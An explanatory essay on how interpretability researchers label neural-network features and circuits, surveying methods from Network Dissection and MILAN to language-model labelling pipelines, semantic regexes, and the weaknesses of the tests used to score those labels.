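For the car diagram, someone applying the test would have to hide the feature visualisations as well as replace the words with symbols, because the visualisations also serve as names. The diagram would then show only a unit that 4b:237 excites at the top and 4b:373 excites at the bottom. That is enough to compute the unit's activation from theirs, but nobody would guess that it had to do with cars.

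McDermott's programmer chose a name before the program could do anything, whereas researchers name features after training. The name doesn't affect the network, but it can affect the diagram. Once someone has called three features "Texas", a fourth that fires on "Houston" seems to belong with them, and one that fires on "Oklahoma" doesn't. The name may therefore influence which features researchers put in the box, and then seem to fit them well.

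### How a group can earn its name

McDermott asked people to withhold a name until they could justify it, and Lindsey and colleagues could reply that they did justify theirs. The "Sacramento" result is hard to explain if the features had nothing to do with states. But it doesn't establish exactly what the features represent. They might represent Texas, or something narrower, such as "the place whose capital is Austin".

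To test the name, researchers could insert the supposed Texas features into another prompt, "The largest city in the state containing Oakland is". If the name is right, the answer should change from "Los Angeles" to "Houston". If the features only carry the link to Austin, it should become "Austin" or stay the same. The name becomes more credible as results like this rule out competing names.

Testing a group of features together gives weaker evidence about each one than testing them individually. If one feature in a group of four is responsible for the entire effect, replacing all four still changes the answer. The group passes, and the other three features keep names that the test doesn't justify. Changing one feature at a time would reveal this, unless two features do the same job and either can make up for a change to the other.

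Researchers can also look at what activates a feature. The viewer for Hanna and colleagues' software shows the snippets of text on which a feature fires most strongly, and the words it makes more and less likely to come next. In one of their examples, a feature seems to fire at the end of plural subjects, as in "the keys on the cabinet". The list of promoted words is particularly useful for checking names like "say Austin", because anyone can see whether "Austin" is at the top. The name "Texas" is harder to check because it is a claim about every text in which the features fire, and the snippets are only a sample of those that activate them most strongly.

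The curve detectors of InceptionV1 may have the most thoroughly justified name in this literature. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these units detect curves. For instance, when they rotate a photograph that activates one of the units, that unit gradually stops firing while the unit for the next orientation starts. Later units that take input from the curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only what they believed they had learned, and the result behaved much like the original. This is close to what McDermott wanted, because a name alone doesn't help someone choose the weights. Olah and colleagues still allow that something else may occasionally activate the units.

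A few mechanisms hardly need a descriptive name, because people can define them without one. An induction head is a component of a language model that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. After "A B … A", it predicts "B". *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests that induction heads have been relatively successful explanations partly because their function concerns sequences of tokens, which the model works with, and nobody defined it beforehand in terms of abstract human ideas. Calling the component G0034 would therefore lose nothing. But some induction heads also respond to looser matches, such as words of the same type, and someone then has to explain what counts as the same type, just as the label "Texas" needs explaining from the start.

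### What has no box

Names also make a graph look complete. The Dallas figure leaves out several parts of the computation, but a reader could easily take it for the whole because each step it shows has a named box.

The fixed attention patterns are the most important omission. Information about Dallas has to move from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The graph shows that it moved, but not why the model took it from "Dallas" rather than from "Fact". If the difficult part of a prompt is choosing which word to take information from, the graph would leave out the explanation the reader most wanted.

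The simplified figure usually omits error nodes too. The "Texas" box would look the same even if a third of its input came from error nodes, which would leave that part of its activation unexplained.

The graph also omits successful inhibition, because only active features become nodes. If one feature inhibits another strongly enough to keep it inactive, neither the inhibited feature nor the edge between them appears. The car diagram can show this inhibition because it includes weights whether or not anything is active. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, an unsigned summary of Anthropic's method, the graphs are harder to interpret when a feature's role is to prevent an output, and only about a quarter of prompts produce a satisfying insight. The Dallas graph is therefore a poor guide to typical graphs, since its prompt has a clear answer and a well-known intermediate step, which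 makes it the kind most likely to work.

A graph for one prompt doesn't show what the model does on other prompts. The model may take the route through Texas for Dallas but rely mainly on a memorised link for a city that people mention more often with its state capital. Researchers could compare graphs for fifty cities, but they would have to decide which groups in different graphs count as the same.

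### Who decides which features belong together

Six features can be divided into groups in 203 ways, and ten in 115,975. Most would look silly, but several may look reasonable. One researcher might group "capital" and "state" as "the question", while another keeps them apart.

A simple way to measure agreement between two researchers is to check, for each pair of features, whether both put them in the same group or both kept them apart. Suppose one researcher groups features P, Q, R and S as PQ and RS, and the other groups them as PQR and S. They agree about three of the six pairs (P and Q together, P and S apart, Q and S apart), so their agreement is 50 per cent. A proper study would correct for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, and compare the names separately, because two people can draw the same box and label it differently. The experts whom Marshall and colleagues interviewed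 couldn't agree on what four circles meant, so experts may also disagree about something as open as a grouping.

The work is also slow. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a project that began with several days of annotating printed activations for the Dallas graph by hand. As a replacement, it proposes running the model on further prompts, called probes, which concern the same concepts in different contexts, and grouping features that respond to the probes in similar ways. A feature that fires whenever Texas comes up would be grouped separately from one that fires only just before the model names a capital.

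This has an advantage over grouping by hand, because the features' behaviour determines the groups and anybody with the same probes can repeat the procedure. But a person or program still has to choose the concepts for the probes. If they all concern cities, states and capitals, the procedure can only distinguish features by how they respond to those. A feature that responds to the word "containing" may be put in whichever group it resembles. The spoon posed the same difficulty for the fur unit in *Feature Visualization*.

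Other recent work has a language model propose the names and treats them cautiously. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), on how AI agents use tools, describes its feature labels as brief "interpretability anchors" to help readers with its tables, not as definitive names for circuits. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) records the label that first led to a feature, but has a language model write a new name from the passages in which the feature fires. The new name may describe a specific narrative operation where the original label named a broad genre. The paper keeps the new name only as long as the activations and later analyses support it, and discards features that mostly track formatting.

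Some researchers are trying to make networks easier to draw. In 2021 Voss and colleagues mentioned the hope that networks with few connections would get rid of the many small weights that diagrams leave out. OpenAI has since trained such a network on Python code, and the Neuronpedia viewer with the vertical lines shows its circuits. With fewer connections, a diagram can omit less, but the remaining neurons are no easier to name. A notice on the site also warns researchers to be careful with the work because nobody has fully validated it.

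## How feature labels are produced

Lindsey and colleagues could name the boxes in the Dallas graph by hand because there were only a few. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 34 million features, and one person working full-time at a minute per label would need roughly 280 years to name them all. Programs therefore write most labels now. Each program starts from a record of when a feature activates, often the same example images or snippets of text that a viewer would see, and turns it into words. The methods differ in which words they allow and how much of the record they use.

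### Picking from a list

The strictest method limits the program to labels from a list that people drew up beforehand. For *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues merged several collections of photographs into a dataset called Broden. People had outlined most of the objects, parts and materials in these photographs, but had labeled textures and scenes only for whole images. Broden's labels are English words, including 584 for objects and 234 for parts.

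To label a unit, the program runs every photograph through the network and finds the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. It stretches the map of activations to the size of the photograph and keeps the region above that level. It then measures how well this region matches the region outlined for each concept:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

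M_k(x) is the region of photograph x where unit k fires strongly, L_c(x) is the region that people marked with concept c, and the bars denote the number of pixels in a region. IoU stands for intersection over union. Suppose that, in a single photograph, the dog-head unit fires in a region of 200 pixels and people marked a head of 300 pixels. If the regions share 100 pixels, together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, and the score is 100/400 = 0.25. The unit gets the label with the highest score if that score is above 0.04.

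The score also falls when the two regions differ in size, so the cut-off is stricter than its very low value suggests. The method sets the unit's region to about 0.5 per cent of the total area. If people marked "sky" on 12.5 per cent of the total area, a unit that fired only on sky could score no more than 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, so the method favours small things.

A label from Network Dissection keeps some of the information in a heatmap, because the program checks where the unit fires. If a dog and a tennis ball always appear together, separate outlines can still show which one the unit responds to. But the program ignores all but the top 0.5 per cent of activations, and treats those alike. Broden also simplifies the outlines. Pixels marked in one of the original collections as part of a cat's left front leg count as "cat" and "leg", without "left front". Such a list has no entry for dog heads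 facing left, so the two mirrored chains in the dog-head circuit would get the same labels.

The program can only return words on the list, and Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit that detects a concept missing from the list will score badly. For one unit, the program chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a photograph of a crosswalk, but only "horizontal lines" would lead a reader to expect the unit to fire on a window blind.

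Bau and colleagues tested whether the list of words was so long that some word would fit any unit. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random combinations of them, which carry the same information as the original units. The number of different concepts that the program could match fell by 80 per cent, so the original matches weren't just a result of the long list.

### Sorting whole photographs

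Outlining objects is slow work. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, describe a method called INVERT that needs to know only which photographs contain a concept. It usually averages the unit's activation over each photograph, which gives one number f(x) per photograph, and then scores each concept by

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|}\sum_{y \in P}\sum_{x \in N} I\big[f(x) < f(y)\big],$$

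where P is the set of photographs with the concept, N is the set without it, and I is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the proportion of pairs in which the photograph with the concept activates the unit more. If two dog photographs have activations of 5 and 2, and three others have 3, 1 and 0, the dog wins five of the six pairs and the score is 0.83. A concept that has nothing to do with the unit should score about 0.5.

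INVERT can also join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". For one unit in the image classifier ResNet18, it produced different labels depending on how many photographs the label had to cover:

| Label | Share of photographs covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
| Recreational vehicle or truck, but not pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| Public transport or motor vehicle, but not car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

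The narrow label sorts the photographs best, while the broad one covers more of what might activate the unit. Bykov and colleagues regard this as a trade-off, and the researcher has to decide how broad a label should be. Someone who saw only the final label wouldn't know that the unit could have been given either of the other labels.

The "not" is useful because it records what leaves the unit relatively inactive, which a grid of the nine strongest photographs can't show. However, INVERT ignores where in the image a unit activates. With ImageNet's categories, which describe whole photographs, it could label a unit "dog" but never "dog head", and a unit for snouts or collars might well be labeled "dog" too. It also ignores the size of the activations, so the score would still be 0.83 if the 5 in the example had been 500.

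Bykov and colleagues add a significance test to check that a label isn't due to chance. Users of the test have to correct for the number of candidate concepts, because the program reports whichever one scores best. The initial candidates were ImageNet's 1,000 categories and 473 broader ones. If a unit had nothing to do with any of them, about 74 would still pass an uncorrected test at the usual 5 per cent level.

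### What a person would write

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, a method that writes phrases to describe units instead of choosing labels from a fixed list. For example, it can write "grass around animals" for a unit that fires on grass near animals but not on other grass, a distinction that no single word in Broden could express.

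MILAN represents a unit by the 15 photographs that activate it most, with a mask marking the regions where it fires. To teach MILAN how people describe such regions, the researchers collected descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven networks. Three people looked at the regions for each unit and wrote down what they had in common. One model learned from these answers how likely a person is to write the description d for a set of regions E. A second model learned how likely people are to write d for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest value of

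$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d).$$

The first term rewards descriptions that suit the regions. On its own, it would produce generic labels, because people often write short, general descriptions, such as "text" for a unit that responds to text on screens. The second term prevents this by penalising descriptions that people use for many units.

Suppose people would label these regions "text" with probability 0.10 and a random unit "text" with probability 0.05. For "text on screens", the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.0005. On the first term alone, "text" scores higher. With the second term included, "text" scores log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 and "text on screens" scores log(0.06/0.0005) = 4.79, so the more specific label ranks first.

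At full strength, the second term also penalises common words such as "the", which makes the labels ungrammatical. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply it by 0.2 and apply it only to a shortlist of descriptions that already suit the regions. In the invented example, the scores become −1.70 and −1.29, so "text on screens" still scores higher, but by a much smaller margin.

MILAN's label inherits the strengths and weaknesses of an example grid with heatmaps. It can describe a relation between things, as with the grass, but it depends on the 15 strongest photographs and uses none that leave the unit inactive. It also depends on the habits of the people who wrote the descriptions, who knew what the regions looked like but not how the network used them. The formula therefore finds a distinctive caption for the pictures, which may not describe the unit.

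Bykov and colleagues object that methods like MILAN explain one neural network with a second one that nobody fully understands either. A wrong label from Network Dissection is easy to trace because anyone can look up the outlines and count the pixels, but there is nothing comparable to check when MILAN makes a mistake, as it once did by calling brass instruments noodle dishes.

### A language-model pipeline in 2026

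General-purpose language models removed the need to collect descriptions of units as training data. The first pipelines to use them, from Bills and colleagues (2023) and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), have a model read the text that activates a feature and write a label. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reprints the prompts from both, with the settings Neuronpedia uses for them.

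The 2023 prompt lists the tokens one below another, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. It ends with the unfinished sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find", which the model completes. This wording suits a neuron that mainly does one thing, so it poorly suits a unit that fires for both cat faces and cars. The 2024 prompt keeps the text readable and puts brackets around the active tokens.

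A more recent pipeline comes from Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. They wanted a program that detects AI-written text and can explain its verdicts, so they needed readable labels for the features it relies on. Their pipeline labels a feature in five steps:

1. It records the feature's strongest activation in each document and sorts the documents into groups from weak to strong, with a separate group for documents that don't activate the feature.
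2. It draws ten documents from across these groups.
3. It cuts each document down to the most active token and the 20 tokens on either side.
4. It puts double angle brackets around every token with more than 10 per cent of the feature's highest activation anywhere.
5. It gives the snippets, arranged by group, to Google's model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and asks what the feature responds to.

The prompt lists several kinds of possible answer, such as punctuation, a set of words, a word in a particular context, a type of situation or a broad topic. The instructions are to be specific, but not so specific that the answer excludes most of the examples. The model has to write a label of at most 20 words, up to three sample words or phrases, and a longer, three-sentence description.

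| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | 5 strongest | 20 strongest | 10, from inactive to strongest |
| Length of each | Up to 64 tokens | Up to 32 tokens | About 41 tokens |
| Marking | A number beside every token | Brackets above 60% of the maximum | Brackets above 10% of the maximum |

The activation threshold for bracketing a word can change the label. Suppose a feature's activation is 10, its maximum, on "terrier" and 4 on "barked". If the threshold is 60 per cent of the maximum, only "terrier" is bracketed, and the model may write "dog breeds". If the threshold is 10 per cent, both words are bracketed, and the model may write "dogs and the noises they make". The numbers in the 2023 format would have shown that the feature activated more strongly on "terrier".

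Including weaker examples also matters, because the snippets that activate a feature most strongly give a language model little information about the rest of the feature's range. People in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments had the same limitation, since they had seen only the most strongly activating photographs.

Dugan and colleagues print the snippets for a feature labeled "arxiv url path indicators". In the strong examples, the marked token is the slash before a paper's number in a link to arXiv, an online archive of research papers. The weakest examples contain links to other publishers' sites, and the inactive ones contain no links. The label captures the topic, but a reader couldn't learn from it that the feature fires on the slash or responds weakly to other links. The longer description has a sentence for weaker activations, but the researchers test the 20-word label, which has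 little room for them.

Labels lack some information because the snippets never contained it. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the documents the model sees, the model will probably write "the word Tom". That label is too broad, as they say labels from such pipelines generally are. Adding a random document where the feature is inactive is unlikely to help, since most documents don't contain "Tom". The useful ones contain "Tom" without "Hello" before it.

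The labelling model has no access to the network itself, so its label only summarises what a person could see in a viewer such as Neuronpedia. The main advantage of using a model is the low price, which Boggust and colleagues put at about a fiftieth of a cent per feature with a small model.

### Labels from the output

All these labels describe what activates a feature. Researchers can also label a feature by its effects. They strengthen it or switch it off and describe how the network's output changes. If strengthening a feature in an image generator makes dogs' heads appear in the pictures, the label might be "draws dog heads". *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent work that does this with image generators, and points out that this method can label only the generator's own features.

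A label of this kind isn't based on the example images, so readers can't use it to predict which inputs will activate the feature. In an image classifier, the dog-head unit and a snout unit might both get the label "raises the scores for terriers and beagles". In the Dallas graph, the name "Texas" describes the inputs that activate a feature, while "say Austin" describes the output a feature promotes. A reader who mistakes one kind of label for the other will make the wrong predictions, even if the label is correct.

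### Labels with a grammar

The label "dogs" for a language model's feature is ambiguous. The feature might fire on the exact word "dogs", on any form of it, or on any word for a dog, including "terrier". Boggust and colleagues designed a notation that requires the labelling model to specify which. They looked through thousands of features on Neuronpedia for recurring patterns and chose three basic elements. A "symbol" is an exact string, a "lexeme" covers a word's different forms, and a "field" covers words with related meanings. A label can put elements in sequence, list them as alternatives, make them optional, or restrict them to a certain context. For example, the field "color" in the context of politics matches the first word of "Green Party" but not of "green apple".

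Semantic regexes are feature labels written in a notation named after the regular expressions that programmers use to search text. A language model writes them from the ten snippets that activate a feature most strongly, so they rest on the same sort of evidence as ordinary labels. The notation leaves less room for padding. For one feature, the ordinary label is a whole clause about years, times and numeric references, while the semantic regex is just the symbol "54". Semantic regexes also vary less. Given different samples of a feature's snippets, the model wrote an identical semantic regex about a third of the time, but it never wrote the same sentence twice when using the 2024 prompt for ordinary labels. On automatic tests of accuracy, semantic regexes do about as well as ordinary labels in some respects and worse in others.

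Boggust and colleagues also tested the labels on 24 AI specialists from their own organisation, using 12 features of GPT-2. Each participant saw three ordinary labels and three semantic regexes, all for different features, without the text they were based on. For each one, the participant wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The researchers ran the phrases through GPT-2 and subtracted the activation for the near miss from the highest activation of the other three.

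On nine of the 12 features, people did as well or better with the semantic regex. One feature fires on "expected to". Its ordinary label also described the phrase as often indicating anticipation, so one person's near miss was a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means, which activated the feature strongly. Another feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone with the semantic regex included "p.m.", but one person with the ordinary label took the label to mean any time in the evening. A semantic regex could also be too short. Many people who saw only the field "days of the week" wrote a single word such as "Monday", which hardly activated the feature, while those who saw the wordier label wrote longer phrases that worked better.

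The evidence for semantic regexes is modest. On average, only six people saw each version of each label. If the two formats were equally good and there were no ties, semantic regexes would still win on at least nine of 12 features about 7 per cent of the time. The researchers also chose features for which both labels were accurate, so the study shows how people understand accurate labels, but not how often labels are accurate.

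Unlike the experiments with example grids, which showed people pictures, this study gave them only words. It didn't include a third group that saw the snippets and no label, which would have shown whether labels or examples are more useful. The participants could use the notation only because a short explanation told them what "symbol", "lexeme" and "field" mean, so a label may need its own legend. That explanation seems to have been enough, since they asked more questions about the ordinary labels.

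The notation doesn't remove all the vagueness of English. One feature, labeled "musician" as a field, fires on famous names such as Taylor Swift. The label wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would also activate it strongly. The word "field" shows that the label covers a whole category, but the reader still has to guess where the category ends.

### Labels from contrasts

Better evidence can help more than better notation. Meissen and colleagues study labels for features of vision models. A multimodal model (a language model that also accepts images) writes these labels from example images. Researchers can also show it images that lack the feature, to keep it from naming some other property that the example images share.

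One study compared three sources of images in which a feature is weak, using synthetic faces, microscope slides of tissue and satellite photographs. The simplest source is a random choice among images with low activation. For the second, a program changes an image's internal representation to weaken the feature, then looks for the real image whose representation is closest to the result. The third is a generator, which turns the representation into a new picture, once with the feature strong and once with it weak. If the feature is glasses, for example, the two pictures should ideally show the same face with and without them.

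The two pictures in each generated pair are meant to differ in exactly one property, so the model only has to describe that difference, and nobody has to list the properties first. On the faces, generated pairs gave the best labels with one of the two labelling models, but random images did better with the other. On the slides and satellite photographs, generated pairs did worse than random images. Meissen and colleagues explain this by the kind of feature involved. Glasses and hats are local, so a generator can remove them without changing the rest of the face. "Open water" may fill a whole satellite photograph, and it isn't clear what the same scene would look like without it. Matching real images did worse than random ones on all three collections, probably because two real images rarely differ in only one respect.

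The best range of activation also depended on the images. Strongly activating examples worked well for the faces, but moderately strong ones were better for the slides and satellite photographs, because the most extreme images were often odd. For example, a feature for unusually pale tissue may activate most on a slide with no tissue, so a model shown only those slides might label the feature "empty slide".

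Selecting examples can also make a feature seem to respond to fewer things than it does. Meissen and colleagues tried an earlier method that keeps only the most similar images among those that activate a feature most strongly. For the unit that fires for both cat faces and cars, this could remove all the cars before the images reached the labelling model, which would then produce the label "cat faces".

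A label based on a generated pair leaves out whatever the two pictures share, which is the reason for using pairs. But it also reflects the generator's biases. If most people with glasses in the training photographs were old, the generator may add wrinkles along with the glasses. The labelling model could then accurately describe the difference between the pictures as "elderly people with glasses", but it can't distinguish wrinkles that came from the feature from wrinkles that came from the generator.

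## How feature labels are tested, and how the tests fail

Any of these methods can produce a plausible but wrong label. To test a label, researchers use it to predict when the feature activates, or what happens when they change the feature, and check how often the predictions are correct. People did this checking at first, but language models now do most of it, and often the same model writes and judges the labels.

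### Asking people whether a phrase fits

Bau and colleagues had online workers judge the labels that the program Network Dissection gave to units in AlexNet, an image classifier, in a version trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, a worker saw 15 photographs with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and answered yes or no to whether a phrase described most of those regions. Workers first judged phrases that people had written for the same units in an earlier study, and Bau and colleagues kept only the units whose phrases the workers accepted. A second group of workers then judged the human-written phrases again, which gives a standard for the program's labels.

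| Layer | Units kept | Human-written phrase accepted again | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 (latest) | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The program did worst in the earliest layer, where Broden's words for colours and textures covered only a minority of the units. Even in the last layer, it scored 20 percentage points below people. The percentages also leave out every unit for which the human-written phrase had failed. In the last layer, that left 194 of the 256 units. The program's labels passed for 71 per cent of those, or about 138 units, which is 54 per cent of all 256.

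The workers saw only the regions that activate a unit most. If all 15 regions show dog heads, a worker should accept "dog", even if the unit doesn't activate for any dog seen from behind. The task can therefore expose a label that doesn't fit the pictures, but not one that fits them and is far too broad.

### Predicting activations from the label

In the method that Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, called simulation, a language model receives the label and a text and predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions â,

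$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}},$$

where the sums run over all tokens in all the texts and a bar denotes an average. A useless label scores about 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

Simulation is expensive because the model has to make a prediction for every token. Detection is simpler. A judge model receives the label and some snippets, and decides which snippets contain a token that activates the feature. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), a pipeline that uses detection and open models costs about 150 times less than simulation with GPT-4. In a related test called fuzzing, the snippets have some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Researchers often score both tests by balanced accuracy:

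$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of active examples accepted} + \text{share of inactive examples rejected}\big)$$

A judge that accepts everything gets 0.5, however many of the examples are active.

In generation tests, a language model writes new texts from the label, and researchers run the network on them to see whether the feature activates, much as participants in Boggust and colleagues' study did by hand. *SAEExplainer* (2026) has the model write five texts that should activate the feature and five neutral ones, then compares the feature's average activation on the two sets. *From Input to Output* (2026) replaces the neutral texts with ones that are close in meaning to the label but should not activate the feature.

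### "Dog" and "poodle face"

Suppose a feature fires on 10 of 100 images, all of which show dogs' faces. One person labels the feature "dog", which matches those ten images and 20 others that show dogs from behind. Another person labels it "poodle face", which matches only three of the ten.

A label's recall is the share of feature-activating images that it matches, and its precision is the share of the images it matches that activate the feature. "Dog" has a recall of 10/10 = 1.0 and a precision of 10/30 = 0.33. "Poodle face" has a recall of 3/10 = 0.3 and a precision of 3/3 = 1.0. Both labels are wrong, and which one scores worse depends on the test. The table is based on three assumptions: the judge applies each label perfectly, the feature is simply on or off, and newly generated dogs show their faces as often as the ones in the collection.

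| Test | "Dog" | "Poodle face" |
|---|---|---|
| People check the ten firing images | Fits 10 | Fits 3 |
| Detection, with all 90 inactive images | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Detection, with only the 20 dogs seen from behind as inactive images | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Simulation | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Generation: share of matching images that fire | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Generation: share of near misses that stay inactive | 1.00 | 0.00 |

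In the ordinary detection test, "dog" correctly classifies all ten images that activate the feature and about 70 of the 90 that don't, so it scores (1 + 0.78)/2 = 0.89. The 20 mistakes lower the score only slightly because most of the inactive images show no dog. Without those easy images, "dog" does no better than chance. The simulation test penalises both labels about equally. The generation test penalises "dog" because two thirds of the new dog images don't activate the feature. Near misses for "dog" might be foxes and cats, which leave the feature inactive as the label predicts, while near misses for "poodle face" might be terrier faces, which all activate it.

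Boggust and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in the standard tests for language models: generation gives low scores to labels that are too broad, while detection and fuzzing give low scores to labels that are too narrow. Fuzzing can still catch some labels that are too broad. For a feature that responds to dog faces, a judge using the label "dog" would wrongly accept a mark on a terrier's tail, while a judge using "dog face" would reject it.

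Labels on real units can fail in the way that "poodle face" does. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, tested neurons of a scene classifier on photographs from Google Images. The neuron labeled "buffet" activated for 84 per cent of photographs of buffets, which sounds like a success, but also for 33 per cent of photographs without one. Suppose one photograph in 100 shows a buffet. Out of 10,000 photographs, the neuron activates for 84 buffets and about 3,240 other scenes, so the label matches only 2.5 per cent of what activates it. (Dalal and colleagues call this low precision rather than low recall, because they treat the neuron as a detector of buffets and not the label as a description of the neuron.)

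One proposal is to publish an error margin with each label, which depends on how strongly the neuron must activate to be counted. The "buffet" neuron exceeds 60 per cent of its maximum activation for only 0.8 per cent of photographs without a buffet. That is still about 80 of the 10,000 photographs, roughly as many as contain a buffet. Combining neurons also reduces false matches. One neuron labeled "skyscraper" activates for 70 per cent of photographs without a skyscraper, but all four neurons in one combination activate together for only 13 per cent.

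The value of a detection score therefore depends on which inactive examples the test uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, counts a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and moderately supported if it predicts activations on unseen examples. Strong support requires counterexamples and hard negatives, which are inactive examples that resemble active ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes finding hard negatives for an SAE feature by taking texts that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature under test. In the same paper, two language models write labels and test each other's, so that neither evaluates its own.

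### Changing the feature

None of these tests shows whether the network uses the feature in the way the label suggests. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the feature, as Lindsey and colleagues did with the Dallas graph. Boggust and colleagues use a faithfulness test in which the model generates one set of texts with the feature strengthened and another with it switched off, and a judge decides whether the label matches them. This test suits a label like "say Austin" better than one like "Texas".

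The edit itself needs care. An SAE reproduces the activations x only approximately, so replacing x with an edited reconstruction changes two things at once: the feature, and everything the SAE failed to reproduce. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the intended change,

$$x' = x + \big(f_i' - f_i(x)\big)\,d_i,$$

where f_i′ is the new activation of feature i and d_i is its direction.

Even a clean edit can give misleading evidence of how a model produces its answer. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which a direction had one part that varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and another, normally dormant, that could change the output. Editing the direction let the signal from the first part activate the second, which changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using. An edit can also leave the answer unchanged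 even though the model was using the direction, if another route compensates.

A natural hope is that SAEs with well-labeled features will also be good for steering, in which researchers strengthen a feature to control what a model writes. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and gave each a label score and a steering score. For steering, a language model judged whether the output expressed the feature's concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which for rankings without ties is

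$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Tau was about 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels was also better at steering in roughly 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for unrelated rankings. The link also depended on the SAE's design, and the estimate was negative for one of the five designs. When Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the model's next-word predictions, steering improved greatly, but the link between label quality and steering disappeared.

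This is a bigger problem for anyone who uses label scores to choose an SAE for steering than for the labels themselves, because the scores measured only whether the labels predicted which texts activate a feature.

### Good scores without the label

The remaining tests depend on a judge that uses the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well a simple rule could do without the label. He used 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen SAE features of GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 snippets that activate the feature and five that don't.

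The active snippets are 17 tokens long, and the software cut them around the token with the strongest activation. In 91.3 per cent of them, the peak is therefore exactly in the middle, and the middle token has a mark. Inactive snippets have no peak, so the software marked tokens elsewhere. If a cue appears in a share p₊ of the active snippets and a share p₋ of the inactive ones, a rule based on that cue alone can reach a balanced accuracy of

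$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + |p_+ - p_-|\big).$$

A cue that appears in 95 per cent of active snippets and 5 per cent of inactive ones would give a score of 0.95. Chen's rule, which was to answer "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark, scored 0.979, while the language models that had the labels scored 0.838. Counting the marks scored 0.969, because inactive snippets had more of them (3.6 on average, compared with 1.9).

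The figure of 0.979 depends on which tokens had marks, which Neuronpedia doesn't store. Chen reconstructed them from what he believes is the right version of the code. If the marks in inactive snippets fell at random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, which isn't reliably better than the judges' scores. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions.

Other pipelines have different cues. Delphi, the open software from the research group EleutherAI, no longer puts the peak in the middle by default. But it marks the same position in every inactive snippet, and a rule based on that position scores 0.978. Ten of the 50 test snippets for each feature also come from the set that the labelling model saw. In the files OpenAI released with its 2023 labels, each neuron's five most strongly activating texts come first. Predicting activity throughout those five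 and nowhere else gives a correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations of the same 400 neurons averaged 0.160.

Most of the evidence suggests that the judges didn't rely on shortcuts. GPT-4 never saw the order of the texts. The fuzzing judges scored below the middle-token rule, so they can't have followed it consistently. Chen looked at three judges' answers on the 16 snippets where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, and most of those answers were correct. However, the judges tended to do better on features where counting marks also worked well, so they may have used that cue to some extent.

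Defenders of the scores can also point to Chen's own remedy. He cut longer snippets from ordinary web text so that the peak fell at a random position, and had a commercial model called Jev simulate 49 features. Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it was given the right labels, and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled among features. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So the labels contain information that a model can use. Jev also ranked the features similarly on the old and new snippets (a rank correlation of 0.73), and Chen's preplanned test didn't show that the cue changes the ranking.

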